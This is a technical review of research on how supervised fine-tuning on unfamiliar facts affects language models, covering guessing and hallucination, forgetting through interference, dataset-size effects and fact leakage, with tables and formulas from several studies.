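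Answer length complicates the comparison. The half-known training answers contained more claims than the all-unknown ones, and the half-known model's biographies were also longer, at about 22 checkable claims each compared with 19. Longer biographies probably include more obscure details, so the half-known model might have done better at equal length. Length is less likely to explain the all-known model's lead, because its training answers contained the most claims.

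The labels are also imperfect. For about a fifth of the claims labelled unknown, the base model never contradicted the claim but produced too few matching answers, so some of these claims were probably known. The exact shape of the relationship remains uncertain because the experiment used one base model and only three mixtures.

Ordinary fine-tuning data seems to sit at the bad end of it. When Becker and colleagues trained the same base model on the original OpenAssistant answers, it refused four biographies and 36.0% of its claims had support. After training on Tülu 3, a much larger instruction dataset, it refused one and 34.4% had support. The two datasets differ in more than size, but the similar results fit the idea that guessing depends more on what the answers are like than on how many there are. (The team also compared several ways of rewriting training answers to suit a model's knowledge,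 which is a question of remedies.)

### Why models guess before fine-tuning, and why they keep doing it

Gekhman and colleagues' base model already answered "Louisiana" to the Benedict question before any fine-tuning. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that pretraining produces such guesses even if the text contains no errors. A model can learn spelling because it follows patterns, but it can't infer a birthday from a person's name, so it must have seen the date to know it.

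Their argument estimates how often a model will need a fact that it has never seen. Suppose 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once. By a statistical rule that goes back to Alan Turing, about 20% of the birthdays mentioned in further text of the same kind will be ones that the training text did not contain at all. A model that has learned to write like its training text will often supply a date anyway, and it will almost always be wrong. For arbitrary facts like these, Kalai and colleagues prove that, with at least 99% probability,

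$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here err is the model's error rate, and *N* is the number of training examples. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by *N*. |*E*_c| is the number of possible wrong answers to question *c*, which is 364 for a birthday. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration. With a singleton rate of 20% and 100 million examples, the two middle terms subtract about 2 percentage points, so a model with δ near zero must be wrong at least about 18% of the time.

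A model could avoid every error by always replying "I don't know", but its probabilities would no longer match the training text, so δ would be large. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, but later training doesn't have to, so the bound does not make hallucination inevitable in a fine-tuned model.

The bound holds even if the pretraining text contains many "I don't know" answers. Where those answers occur probably explains the apparent conflict with the TriviaQA experiment. People write "I don't know" when they lack a fact themselves, which is weak evidence of what a model won't know. Kang and colleagues used it as the answer to the questions that their own model got wrong.

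Kalai and colleagues argue that developers don't train the guessing away because the tests they use to compare models reward it. If a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a guess with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p*, while "I don't know" always scores 0. Even a 1-in-365 guess at a birthday scores better on average than declining to answer. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the other gave partial credit.

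*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and declined to answer the rest. Ranking the models by accuracy therefore puts o4-mini first, although it made more than three times as many errors.

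A simple safeguard, answering each question twice and declining if the answers disagree, reduced errors in all four of the leading models tested. But it also reduced accuracy, from 49% to 42% for GPT-5. When the prompt explained the scoring and each wrong answer lost a point, the safeguard improved all four models' scores. GPT-5's average rose from 0.18 to 0.30.

This argument applies only indirectly to SFT. The SFT loss measures how well the model's predictions match a training answer, not whether they are true, so it does not penalize "I don't know" where that is the training answer. In its 2025 research summary *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI acknowledges that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. They influence which data and models developers choose.

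Reinforcement learning trains a model directly on its score. Kang and colleagues gave Llama 2 a reward of +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, so a random guess among four options scores −1.75 on average. As questions became less familiar, the model guessed more often if declining also scored −3, and declined more often if declining scored 0.

The argument about scoring gives no reason to expect that a larger SFT dataset will cause more guessing. It does show a weakness in the accuracy-based early stopping that Gekhman and colleagues used, because a model that admits it doesn't know scores no higher on accuracy than one that guesses wrongly.

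## Why does learning new facts make a model lose old ones?

After training on new facts, Kaplan and colleagues' small model lost about 15 percentage points of accuracy on questions it had answered correctly before, although none of the new facts contradicted the old ones. Researchers have proposed that training teaches the model to answer whether or not it has stored the relevant fact, that the model runs out of storage, or that the new facts interfere with stored facts about similar things. The evidence mainly supports interference, but the most detailed theory of interference doesn't fit all the measurements.

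### What each explanation predicts

SFT trains a model to answer every training question, including those about facts it hasn't learned. If this habit of answering without the facts also displaces answers the model has already learned, forgetting should depend on how many new facts are in the training set, not on what they are about.

Limited storage could also cause forgetting. If the weights are nearly full, each new fact has to displace old information. Forgetting should then grow with the number of new facts and affect a wide range of old ones, whatever the new facts are about.

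The forgetting could instead come from interference. A model represents similar things in similar ways, so training it to associate one town with a country also slightly changes its answers about other towns. If interference is the cause, learning facts about things unlike anything the model knows should cause almost no forgetting, however many facts it learns.

### A million invented places

To distinguish between these predictions, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and trained Qwen 2.5-1.5B on one question about each, "Which country is X located in?" They named some places by cutting real place names into tokens and recombining them, so Bergamo and Pasadena produced "Bergadena". Other places got a random identifier, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". They paired each place with a real country at random and used training sets of 1,000 to 1,000,000 places.

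The model learned every new fact in every run, and it still answered at least 90% of the known training questions correctly. But its accuracy on held-out known facts depended heavily on the labels. Accuracy fell 39 percentage points from its peak with a million name-like places, compared with 0 to 4 points with identifiers at every size.

Changing the answers made little difference. When the team replaced the real countries with invented country names or identifiers, the model still lost 38 to 41 points after training on a million places with name-like labels, and 4 points after training on a million places labelled with identifiers.

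This is strong evidence against the answering habit as the main cause of forgetting, because both kinds of training set had the same number of unknown questions and trained the model to answer all of them. It is not evidence against the habit as a cause of guessing, because the test covered only facts the model already knew, and blind guesses are answers to questions it could never have known the answer to.

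Storage also looks like a poor explanation. Choosing one of about 200 countries takes roughly 7.6 bits, so the answers for a million places amount to 7.6 million bits, in a model with 1.5 billion weights. The identifier runs confirm that there was room. Comparisons between models of different sizes are less clear. Kaplan and colleagues' larger models forgot less, as limited storage would predict, but Dang and colleagues found the opposite when they made one type of fact entirely new. After one epoch, accuracy on that type had fallen by 52% in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 81% in one with 8 billion and 74% in one with 32 billion. (They trained the two larger models at half the learning rate.)

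The identifiers all begin with "Loc_", which real questions never contain, so the model might learn to use the new facts only when it sees that prefix. Kaplan and colleagues therefore made two intermediate kinds of label by replacing one or two tokens of each invented name with tokens from identifiers. Before any fine-tuning, they measured the cosine similarity between the base model's representation of each label and its representations of real cities. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors (lists of numbers) that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. They then trained on 10,000 places with each kind of label.

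| Label | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy on held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 pp |
| Name with two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 pp |
| Name with one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 pp |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 pp |

Forgetting rises step by step with similarity, which is hard to explain with a simple on/off switch. The similarities come from the model's last layer, but their order was the same at every layer past the earliest ones. However, each replaced token makes a label both less like a city and more clearly artificial, so four data points cannot fully separate the two effects.

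The team also looked for signs of interference inside the model by comparing its hidden states, the vectors it computes at each layer, for held-out places before and after training. They measured drift as one minus the cosine similarity. In a middle layer, the hidden states drifted by about 5% during the first epoch whether the new places had names or identifiers, probably because the model was learning the question format. Drift then stayed near 5% with identifiers but rose to about 11% with names. Self-distillation, which reduces forgetting, also kept drift near 5%.

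### A memory that adds everything together

Kaplan and colleagues explain these results by treating the model's factual knowledge as an associative memory, a single matrix that stores many pairs on top of each other. Each subject *x* has a key *k*ₓ, the vector that represents it inside the model. Each possible answer *y* has a vector *u*_y. If *f*(*x*) is the stored answer for *x*, the memory is

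$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)}\,k_x^\top$$

and the score of answer *y* for a subject *h* is

$$s_y(h) = u_y^\top W k_h = \sum_x (u_y \cdot u_{f(x)})\,(k_x \cdot k_h)$$

The model gives the answer with the highest score. The dot stands for the inner product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Every stored fact contributes to the sum for Milan in proportion to how much its key overlaps with Milan's key.

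Fine-tuning on a new subject *j* with answer *a* adds another term to the matrix. For one training step with learning rate η, differentiating the loss gives

$$\Delta W = \eta\,(u_a - \bar{u}_j)\,k_j^\top$$

where *ū*ⱼ is the average of the answer vectors, weighted by the probabilities that the model currently gives them for *j*. The step therefore raises the correct answer and lowers whatever the model was predicting. Its effect on the old subject *h* is

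$$\Delta s_y(h) = \eta\,\big(u_y \cdot (u_a - \bar{u}_j)\big)\,(k_j \cdot k_h)$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Italy's score for Milan is 0.6 higher than Greece's. The model is now learning that Bergadena is in Greece, but it starts with a probability of 0.9 for Italy and 0.1 for Greece. Suppose also that the two answer vectors are at right angles with length 1, and that the learning rate is 0.1. If the keys for Bergadena and Milan overlap by 0.7, the training step raises Greece's score for Milan by 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.063 and lowers Italy's by the same amount. Italy's lead shrinks to 0.474, and five such facts would make the model answer Greece for Milan. With an overlap of 0.05, it would take 67 such facts.

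In the experiment, the new places belonged to randomly chosen countries, so their pushes partly cancelled. Random pushes add up more slowly than pushes in one direction, and their typical total grows with the square root of the sum of their squares. This is why the theory measures interference by the accumulated squared overlap,

$$S_h = \sum_{j=1}^{M} (k_j \cdot k_h)^2$$

where *M* is the number of new facts. The chance of forgetting *h* is then roughly

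$$\Pr[\text{forget } h] \approx g\!\left(\frac{m_h}{\eta\sqrt{S_h/d}}\right)$$

Here *m*ₕ is the lead of the correct answer before fine-tuning, *d* is the number of entries in each vector, and *g* is a function that decreases as the fraction grows. More new facts, greater overlap and a higher learning rate all increase forgetting, while a larger lead reduces it. That fits the finding that models forgot MaybeKnown facts more than HighlyKnown ones. The formula for a single step also explains why forgetting levels off. Once the model predicts the new answer with near certainty, *u*ₐ and *ū*ⱼ are almost equal and the push disappears.

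### Checking the theory against its own measurements

The theory says that Kaplan and colleagues' identifiers do little harm because their overlap with real places is small. But the measured similarity was 0.45, which is not small, and squared overlap adds up over a million facts:

- A million identifiers: 1,000,000 × 0.45² ≈ 202,500
- Ten thousand name-like places: 10,000 × 0.71² ≈ 5,000

By this measure, the identifiers should interfere far more than the names, with about 40 times the accumulated overlap, but they caused a loss of at most 4 percentage points, against 10.3 for the names. Using average similarities doesn't explain this mismatch. The identifiers' total is at least 202,500, because the average of the squares can't be lower than the square of the average. The total for 10,000 names is at most 10,000, because cosine similarity can't exceed 1.

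The definition of overlap doesn't resolve this either. Kaplan and colleagues' derivation uses the plain inner product of two keys, which equals the cosine similarity if the keys have length 1. Under this derivation, the identifiers would be less harmful than the names only if their typical overlap were less than a tenth of the names'.

The theory might still hold if the similarity measure were corrected. Much of the raw similarity may be common to everything the model represents. When the team averaged over all of a label's tokens, even identifiers came close to the maximum similarity to real cities in the middle layers. Because the new places were spread evenly over the countries, pushes through such a common component should largely cancel. If it accounted for 0.43 of each similarity, for example, 0.02 would remain for identifiers and 0.28 for names, and the totals would be 400 and 784,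 which is the right order. This is a guess, and Kaplan and colleagues do not make the correction.

The derivation also assumes that every new fact has a different answer, whereas a million places shared the world's countries as answers. It treats the keys as fixed, but the drift measurements show that they moved, most of all where forgetting was worst. Finally, it gives only an upper limit on the random part of the disturbance, so a larger *S* allows more forgetting but doesn't guarantee it.

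Kaplan and colleagues present the theory as qualitative, meaning it can predict which conditions are worse but not by how much. It correctly ranks the four kinds of label when the number of facts is the same, and correctly predicts that a larger number of name-like facts does more harm. It can't yet predict whether a large set of dissimilar facts is safer than a small set of similar ones, which would be useful to know when choosing training data.

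### New answers in the wrong places

The formula also implies that a newly learned answer should become more likely for other, similar questions. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) observed this with single texts in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*. In one case, they trained a model on a passage about hurricanes that names vermilion as the colour most associated with joy. The model then also used "vermilion" for the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin.

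Their dataset, Outlandish, has 1,320 short texts, ranging from plain true statements to randomly reordered words. Each contains one of 12 keywords, which are colours, places, jobs or foods. The team ran a separate experiment for each text, inserting it into 20 to 40 consecutive batches of eight examples during ordinary training. They then measured how much more likely the keyword *w* had become after unrelated openings *T* on the same theme, such as "The color of the sand typically is":

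$$S_{\text{prime}} = \text{average over } T \text{ of } \frac{P_{\text{after}}(w \mid T)}{P_{\text{before}}(w \mid T)}$$

The best predictor of this leakage was how surprising the keyword had been in its own text. Leakage was substantial when the model had given the keyword a probability below about 1 in 1,000, and slight when the probability was higher. The pattern held for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models. It appeared after the model had seen a text only three times, even when those times were 20 batches apart. Leakage was much weaker when the opening was about a different theme, so a text about a colour had little effect on questions about jobs.

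Sun and colleagues then reduced the surprise directly by rewriting the 48 texts that had leaked most, adding intermediate details that made the keyword easier to predict. The median leakage score fell by 75% in PaLM 2 and by 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original statements. Choosing the worst cases may exaggerate the improvement, but two other ways of expanding the texts helped less, which supports surprise as a cause.

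The reason for the effect is still unclear. The model has to change its probabilities more to learn a surprising text, so it might leak more simply because it has more to learn. Learning and leakage rose together over the first few steps in PaLM 2, but not in Llama or Gemma. The associative memory does not explain the threshold either. The size of a single update depends on one minus the probability of the correct answer, which is almost the same whether that probability is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000.

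Stranger facts don't always leak more. *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) describes a model that was trained on the false claim that mammals appeared 79 million years ago and then gave "79" for mammals' running speed. Randomly jumbled facts and mundane facts both leaked much less than such coherent falsehoods. The result for jumbled facts resembles the one for identifiers.

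Leakage can also occur without forgetting. A keyword whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 has a score of 100, but the model will still usually say something else. The experiments show how one text can affect many answers, but not how many correct answers a realistic training set would displace.

### Attention or stored associations?

These studies leave open which part of the model changes. A transformer, the standard design for language models, has attention layers and feed-forward layers. When the model predicts a token, the attention layers determine how much information it takes from each earlier token. The feed-forward layers process each token separately, and many researchers think these layers hold most of the stored associations.

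Dang and colleagues suspected that changes in attention caused the forgetting, so they measured how much attention their models gave to a person's name just before producing a fact about that person. As the share of unknown facts in training rose, attention to the name and accuracy both fell. A model that draws less on the name has to rely more on the rest of the question, which is much the same for everyone.

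This would explain why the wording of a question matters so much. The team trained models on unknown facts in one reasoning task, such as whether the number of someone's birth year is odd, and then tested related questions. They report the fall in performance compared with training on known facts, averaged over their 12 tasks:

| Test question | Tokens shared with the trained question | Fall in performance |
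|---|---|---|
| The trained question | 100% | 25.6% |
| Same meaning, similar wording | 97% | 18.8% |
| Different meaning, similar wording | 89% | 16.6% |
| Same meaning, different wording | 62% | 6.7% |
| Different meaning, different wording | 52% | 5.9% |

The question of whether the year is even uses nearly the same words, so it belongs to a group that showed more interference than questions that kept the meaning but changed the words. Interference depends on a question's wording as well as the name of its subject.

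To test whether attention was the cause, Dang and colleagues added a strong penalty for changing the outputs of the attention layers. Accuracy improved substantially on both the affected type of fact and real questions from EntityQuestions. But on the real questions, the attention weight on the subject's name fell even further than without the penalty, so a recovery in that weight can't explain the improvement there. The penalty may have worked by limiting changes to the model more generally, since an attention layer's output also depends on the feed-forward layers before it.

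Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, found evidence suggesting that this forgetting happens in the feed-forward layers. They trained a small transformer from scratch on biographies of 64,000 invented people, each with six facts such as a birthplace and an employer. They then fine-tuned it on new people. Performance on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the model had learned much about the new ones, and it fell further when there were more new people. Mixing in old biographies helped the model recover later but did not prevent the initial fall.

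The attention patterns hardly changed during this collapse. The team also reproduced the main results in a network with no attention layers, just 256 hidden units trained to match 8,192 keys with 30 possible values. Kaplan and colleagues found consistent results in a real language model. When they trained only the feed-forward layers and froze everything else, accuracy on held-out known facts ended at 78.2%, nearly the same as the 78.0% they got when they trained all the weights.

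The two sets of attention measurements may be compatible because they use different baselines. Zucchet and colleagues compared a model with itself before fine-tuning, while Dang and colleagues compared it with a model fine-tuned on known facts. Training on known facts seems to increase attention to names, so some of the drop that Dang and colleagues reported could come from higher attention in their comparison model. Changes in attention may still contribute to forgetting, but they don't seem necessary for it.

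The early collapse that Zucchet and colleagues observed is harder to reconcile with the question-answering experiments, where accuracy fell more slowly, as the model learned the unknown facts. They attribute the collapse to overconfidence. Their model already gave confident wrong answers about people it had never seen, and fine-tuning had to undo those answers before it could teach the right ones. In the associative-memory formula, this corresponds to a large update away from a confident wrong prediction, which disturbs old facts before the new answer becomes the model's top prediction. Training on more biographies was not harmful in itself. When a similar model was fine-tuned on people it had rarely seen in pretraining, its accuracy on them rose from about 50% to nearly 70%, with no comparable collapse.

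### Erased, or only harder to recall?

A wrong answer about Milan could mean that the model has lost the fact or that it can no longer retrieve it. In the associative memory, fine-tuning only adds terms, so the original link between Milan and Italy is still part of the sum. The model gives the wrong answer because Greece now scores higher than Italy.

Experiments also suggest that a model keeps some of the facts it seems to have lost. Zucchet and colleagues sometimes saw a model's performance on people it had learned about earlier fall and then improve again, although training never included those people again. However, repeated training on new groups of people eventually left almost no sign of the earlier knowledge.

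The best evidence comes from Dang and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model on unknown facts and then on a smaller set of known ones. When the known facts made up 20% of the training data, final accuracy on the test questions was close to that of a model trained only on known facts. The people in the test questions did not appear in the fine-tuning data, so the model could not have relearned their details. The final stage must have made existing knowledge easier to reach, and it helped even with types of fact it did not include. The overall trends were the same after 20 epochs, when the model answered over 95% of the unknown training questions correctly. However, the unknown facts concerned only 1,000 invented people, and old facts may be harder to recover after training on far more new ones.

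Failures of recall are also common in released models. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, separated facts that a model has not stored from facts that it has stored but cannot produce. Failures of recall made up more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors. Leading models could not directly recall 26–34% of the facts tested, but this fell to 11–12% when they reasoned before answering. The study did not compare models before and after fine-tuning, so it doesn't show that SFT causes such failures. Researchers could test for them by letting a fine-tuned model reason before it answers and counting how many of the lost facts it recovers. Kaplan and colleagues used models that answer directly, and did not determine how much of the forgetting they measured is a failure of recall.

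## Do factual answers get worse as the number of examples grows?

Factual accuracy can fall as a fine-tuning set grows, but how far depends on which facts the extra examples contain. In the most detailed experiment on dataset size, accuracy dropped by about 10 percentage points when the examples contained facts the model had never got right, but hardly changed when they contained facts it already got right fairly often. Some other experiments found damage after only ten examples, while others found none after 250,000.

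### From 60 examples to 1,920

Ye and colleagues fine-tuned five of Meta's base models: Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion. They used the EntityQuestions dataset, as Gekhman and colleagues had. The training questions and the main test came from ten topics about locations, and a second test came from the other 14 topics.

They first measured how often each base model gave the right answer for each fact. For every topic, they wrote 21 sentence openings, such as "Painblanc is located in", and had the model complete each one 10 times. The model's mastery of a fact is the share of these 210 completions that contained the right answer. Llama 3 8B never gave the right answer for 18,456 of the 75,944 training facts, and gave it more than 75% of the time for 7,436.

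The team sorted the facts into five bands of mastery and trained separate models on each band, with training sets ranging from 60 examples to the whole band. A test answer counted as correct if the right name or a listed synonym appeared anywhere in the model's output, which was limited to 16 tokens, so a slightly wordy answer was not marked wrong.

Accuracy in the Llama 3 models rose between 60 and 240 examples and then generally fell. Models trained on a whole band were close to their worst. For Llama 3 8B, the results on the location questions were:

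| Mastery of the training facts | Accuracy after 240 examples | Accuracy after 1,920 examples | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55.33% | 44.96% | −10.37 pp |
| Up to 25% | 57.96% | 52.43% | −5.53 pp |
| 25–50% | 59.32% | 58.80% | −0.52 pp |
| 50–75% | 59.12% | 57.70% | −1.42 pp |
| Over 75% | 53.97% | 55.22% | +1.25 pp |

Ye and colleagues conclude that 240 examples work best whatever the training data. That claim is too strong for the best-known facts, where accuracy was slightly higher with 1,920 examples, although the difference is within the variation between runs. On the 14 other topics, the changes were smaller, from a loss of 3.0 points to a gain of 1.0.

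More examples also mean more training steps, but the table suggests that the extra steps alone don't explain most of the drop in accuracy. All five larger runs took 240 steps instead of 30. If the extra steps were harmful in themselves, accuracy should have dropped in every band, but most of the drop came from the two least-known bands. The experiment can't separate the number of unfamiliar facts from the number of steps spent on them, because both rise together in a single epoch.

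Llama 3 8B did not learn most of the unfamiliar facts. After training on 240 facts from the 0% band, it answered 12.1% of those training questions correctly, or 29. After one pass over 1,920, it answered 16.6%, or about 318, but its accuracy on other questions had fallen by 10 points.

### What the 14-point figure compares

The paper's headline fall of up to 14 points matches the largest gap in its text, which is 13.69 percentage points for Llama 3 8B. That gap appears to compare 1,920 examples from the 0% band with 240 examples from the 25–50% band, so the two sets differ in content as well as size.

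The other averages that Ye and colleagues report make it possible to split this gap, in either of two ways:

- Replacing 240 examples from the 25–50% band with 240 from the 0% band costs 4.83 points. Increasing those to 1,920 costs another 8.86.
- Increasing the examples from the 25–50% band to 1,920 costs 1.63 points. Replacing them with 1,920 from the 0% band costs another 12.06.

The increase in size therefore costs 8.86 points with facts the model never got right and 1.63 with moderately known ones. No single figure gives the cost of more data on its own. (The table above shows 10.37 where these averages give 8.86, apparently because it comes from different runs.)

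The accuracy score should also be interpreted carefully, because Ye and colleagues divided the test questions into the same five bands and gave each band equal weight, although the bands differ greatly in size. For Llama 3 8B, the best-known band has 915 of the 9,555 location questions and the "up to 25%" band has 3,664, but each contributes a fifth of the score.

Counting every question equally gives much lower accuracies and changes some of the rankings. Among the models trained on 1,920 examples, the one trained on the "up to 25%" band moves from fourth place to second, with 42.2%. The 25–50% band still comes first, with 44.4%, and the 0% band last, with 31.4%. The conclusion about unfamiliar facts still holds, but the advice about which known facts to train on depends partly on how the questions are weighted.

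### Why 240 is not a general limit

An earlier paper from the same group, *60 Data Points are Sufficient to Fine-Tune LLMs for Question-Answering* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2024), put the best number of examples even lower. It tested Llama 2 7B and 13B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2 7B with six training set sizes. Most of the models performed at or near their best with 60 examples, which is only four weight updates at a batch size of 16.

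Results from such short runs vary a lot with the choice of examples. The team drew five random training sets for each condition. Llama 2 13B averaged 42.7%, with a standard deviation of 7.5 points, after training on 60 facts it had never got right. Differences of a few points between neighbouring training-set sizes could easily be due to chance. The group acknowledges in the later paper that the best size depends on the model and the training settings.

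An early peak makes sense in these experiments because a base model needs very few examples to learn to reply with a short answer. None of the facts it then learns appear in the test, so further examples add little useful training and can still make its answers worse. When a task takes longer to learn, more examples can keep helping. O'Neill and colleagues, for instance, found that fresh examples lowered the loss on unseen data.

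Even on factual questions, accuracy doesn't always decline after its peak. In *LoRAMoE*, Dou, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained Llama 2 7B on about 250,000 closed-book questions from TriviaQA, Natural Questions and HotpotQA. Accuracy rose sharply over roughly the first 1,000 examples and then stayed fairly stable. On TriviaQA questions that did not overlap with the training set, it ended at 36.2%, up from 33.5% before fine-tuning. On Natural Questions, it ended at 12.8%, up from 7.8%.

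Much of that training set was probably unfamiliar to the base model, since it correctly answered only 18.5% of the full Natural Questions test and 11.2% of HotpotQA. One likely reason for the different result is that each dataset mixed familiar and unfamiliar facts, while Ye and colleagues trained on one level of mastery at a time. Dang and colleagues found that unknown facts did much less harm when known facts of the same type accompanied them. But Dou and colleagues did not sort their questions by familiarity, so this explanation is untested.

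### How far the models moved

To investigate the decline, Ye and colleagues compared each fine-tuned Llama 3 8B with the base model on the best-known test questions, using the KL divergence between their predictions for the first token of the answer. Base models often give high probability to filler words such as "the", which fine-tuning suppresses. That change would dominate the comparison, so they kept only the ten tokens that the fine-tuned model scored highest and rescaled each model's probabilities for those tokens to sum to 1.

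The divergence fell between 60 and 240 examples, then rose. Ye and colleagues attribute the high starting value to unstable training on too few examples. The later rise was largest for the two least-known bands, and accuracy on the same questions fell as the divergence rose.

A large divergence is more worrying on these questions than elsewhere, because the base model usually answered them correctly. But the divergence and the drop in accuracy are only correlated. Repeated updates on unfamiliar facts could cause both independently.

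The team's other test was an intervention. They ranked every weight by its relative change,

$$r_i = \frac{|s_i - p_i|}{|p_i|}$$

where *p*ᵢ is the weight's value before fine-tuning and *s*ᵢ its value afterwards. They then set the weights that had changed most back to their original values. For the model trained on 1,920 facts from the 0% band, restoring 20% of the weights raised accuracy from 44.96% to 54.81%. Accuracy on the new training facts fell only from 16.56% to 15.16%.

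The paper describes up to 90% of the changes as unnecessary, meaning 90% of the total relative change, which is concentrated in about a fifth of the weights. Relative change exaggerates the movement of weights that start near zero. A weight that goes from 0.00001 to 0.0001 has a relative change of 9, while one that goes from 0.1 to 0.11 has a relative change of 0.1, even though it moved about 110 times as far. The result therefore does not show that 90% of the fine-tuning was unnecessary.

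It does show that the larger training sets taught the model something useful. The best accuracy that Ye and colleagues reached by restoring weights was:

| Mastery of the training facts | 240 examples | 1,920 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 59.77% | 55.44% |
| Up to 25% | 59.81% | 58.33% |
| 25–50% | 60.40% | 62.21% |
| 50–75% | 59.91% | 60.02% |
| Over 75% | 54.69% | 58.66% |

After some of the weights were restored to their values before fine-tuning, the models trained on 1,920 examples beat those trained on 240 in two bands and roughly tied with them in a third. The larger sets seem to have both helped and harmed the models, with the restoration removing more of the harm than of the benefit.

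These are the best results from several attempts, chosen by test accuracy, so they are somewhat optimistic. The method is also fragile, since restoring 40% of the weights instead of 20% left the model trained on 1,920 examples from the 50–75% band with an accuracy of 6.92%.

### Adding between one and 3,000 new facts

Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, varied the number of unknown facts directly. They used LoRA to teach between one and 3,000 facts to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions. The facts came from DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia. After ten epochs of training, the model had learned nearly all of the facts.

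The team tested the model on all 21,036 of their DBpedia questions, including the ones used in training. They used a simplified version of SliCK to count how many questions moved to a worse category, for example from HighlyKnown to MaybeKnown. They also used two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and TruthfulQA. TruthfulQA contains questions that people often answer with a popular misconception.

| New facts | New facts learned | Questions that moved to a worse category | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
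|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 38.2% | 67.7% |
| 1 | 100% | 5.3% | 35.9% | 68.2% |
| 10 | 100% | 24.5% | 30.5% | 61.5% |
| 50 | 100% | 14.8% | 30.6% | 66.0% |
| 100 | 98% | 17.2% | 30.4% | 66.3% |
| 500 | 100% | 19.5% | 29.0% | 64.9% |
| 3,000 | 98% | 23.5% | 29.4% | 57.9% |

The damage does not grow steadily with the number of facts. TruthfulQA scores fell by 7.7 points with ten facts and by 8.8 with 3,000. MMLU scores dropped at ten facts, mostly recovered at 50, and fell well below their starting point only at 3,000. Mistral 7B had a similar sharp drop at ten facts, with a small recovery at 100.

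Training on ten facts seems to be a special case. The facts fit into a single batch, so ten epochs meant ten updates, all on the same ten answers. The model began to repeat itself. It gave 22,804 distinct answers across the DBpedia tests, down from 48,136, and answered "Alençon", a town in France, 9,393 times. This resembles Kang and colleagues' blind guess. More data helped in this case, as the repetition was much milder with 50 facts, which gave a wider range of answers.

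Refusals disappeared even faster. Before training, the model refused to answer 3,189 of the questions, or 15%. After training on one new fact it refused 758, and after ten it refused none, so a larger dataset could hardly make this worse.

Pletenev and colleagues recommend mixing in facts the model already knows, but their results are uneven. When they added ten known facts for each of the 3,000 new ones, the share of questions that moved to a worse category fell from 23.5% to 14.9%. But the model learned only 48% of the new facts, so it may have forgotten less because it learned less. Its TruthfulQA score was also lower, at 26.3%. With one known fact for each new one, the model learned 92% of the new facts and its MMLU score rose from 57.9% to 62.3%, but its TruthfulQA score fell to 25.7%.

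Known facts could even do harm in very small training sets. Adding ten known facts to a single new one lowered the TruthfulQA score from 35.9% to 32.2%, while adding ten paraphrases of the new fact instead left it almost unchanged at 35.6%. Some of the loss on TruthfulQA may therefore come from training on short answers to varied questions, whether or not the facts are new.

Kaplan and colleagues found that the number of new facts also poorly predicts how much factual answers get worse in larger experiments, which used up to a million invented places.

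### From thousands of instructions to millions

Most fine-tuning sets contain many kinds of task, and factual questions are only a small part. Dou and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on three million examples covering seven kinds of task, including translation, summarisation and closed-book questions. Accuracy on TriviaQA questions that didn't overlap with the training data fell from 33.5% to 21.6%, and to 15.7% with ten million examples.

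Training on three million examples lowered accuracy by only about one point on the full TriviaQA test, which includes questions that overlap with the training data. Such overlap can hide a large loss. HotpotQA accuracy instead rose from 11.2% to 13.4% with three million examples, then fell to 7.6% with ten million. The largest set added new kinds of task, such as writing database queries, so its extra losses may come from those tasks as well as from its size.

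A lower score on such a test doesn't always mean the model has lost the fact. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Saying*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on medical multiple-choice questions whose training answers included explanations. The share of TriviaQA answers that exactly matched a reference answer fell from 65.0% to 44.0%. The team examined 300 questions that the model had answered correctly before training but now got wrong by this measure. In 77.3% of cases, the answer failed to match because of its format or length. When the prompt included four solved examples, the model answered 90% of the 300 correctly.

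Format is a less convincing explanation for the drop in accuracy that Dou and colleagues found. They trained another model on the three million examples without the closed-book questions, and then on the closed-book questions alone. The second stage should have restored the short-answer format, but the model reached only 13.7% on the TriviaQA questions with no overlap, compared with 36.2% for a model trained only on closed-book questions. Dou and colleagues call this irreversible forgetting, but their evidence shows only that this retraining did not recover the answers.

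For long answers, the best comparison comes from Becker and colleagues, who fine-tuned one copy of Qwen 3 4B on 3,468 OpenAssistant examples and another on the far larger Tülu 3 dataset. They also fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on the same OpenAssistant examples and compared the result with the institute's own version, which was fine-tuned on an instruction dataset called Dolci. The shares below exclude refusals, and the counts of false claims are calculated from those shares.

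| Base model | Fine-tuning data | WildHalu claims supported | Biography claims supported | Supported biography claims | False biography claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B | OpenAssistant | 76.6% | 36.0% | 5,061 | About 9,000 |
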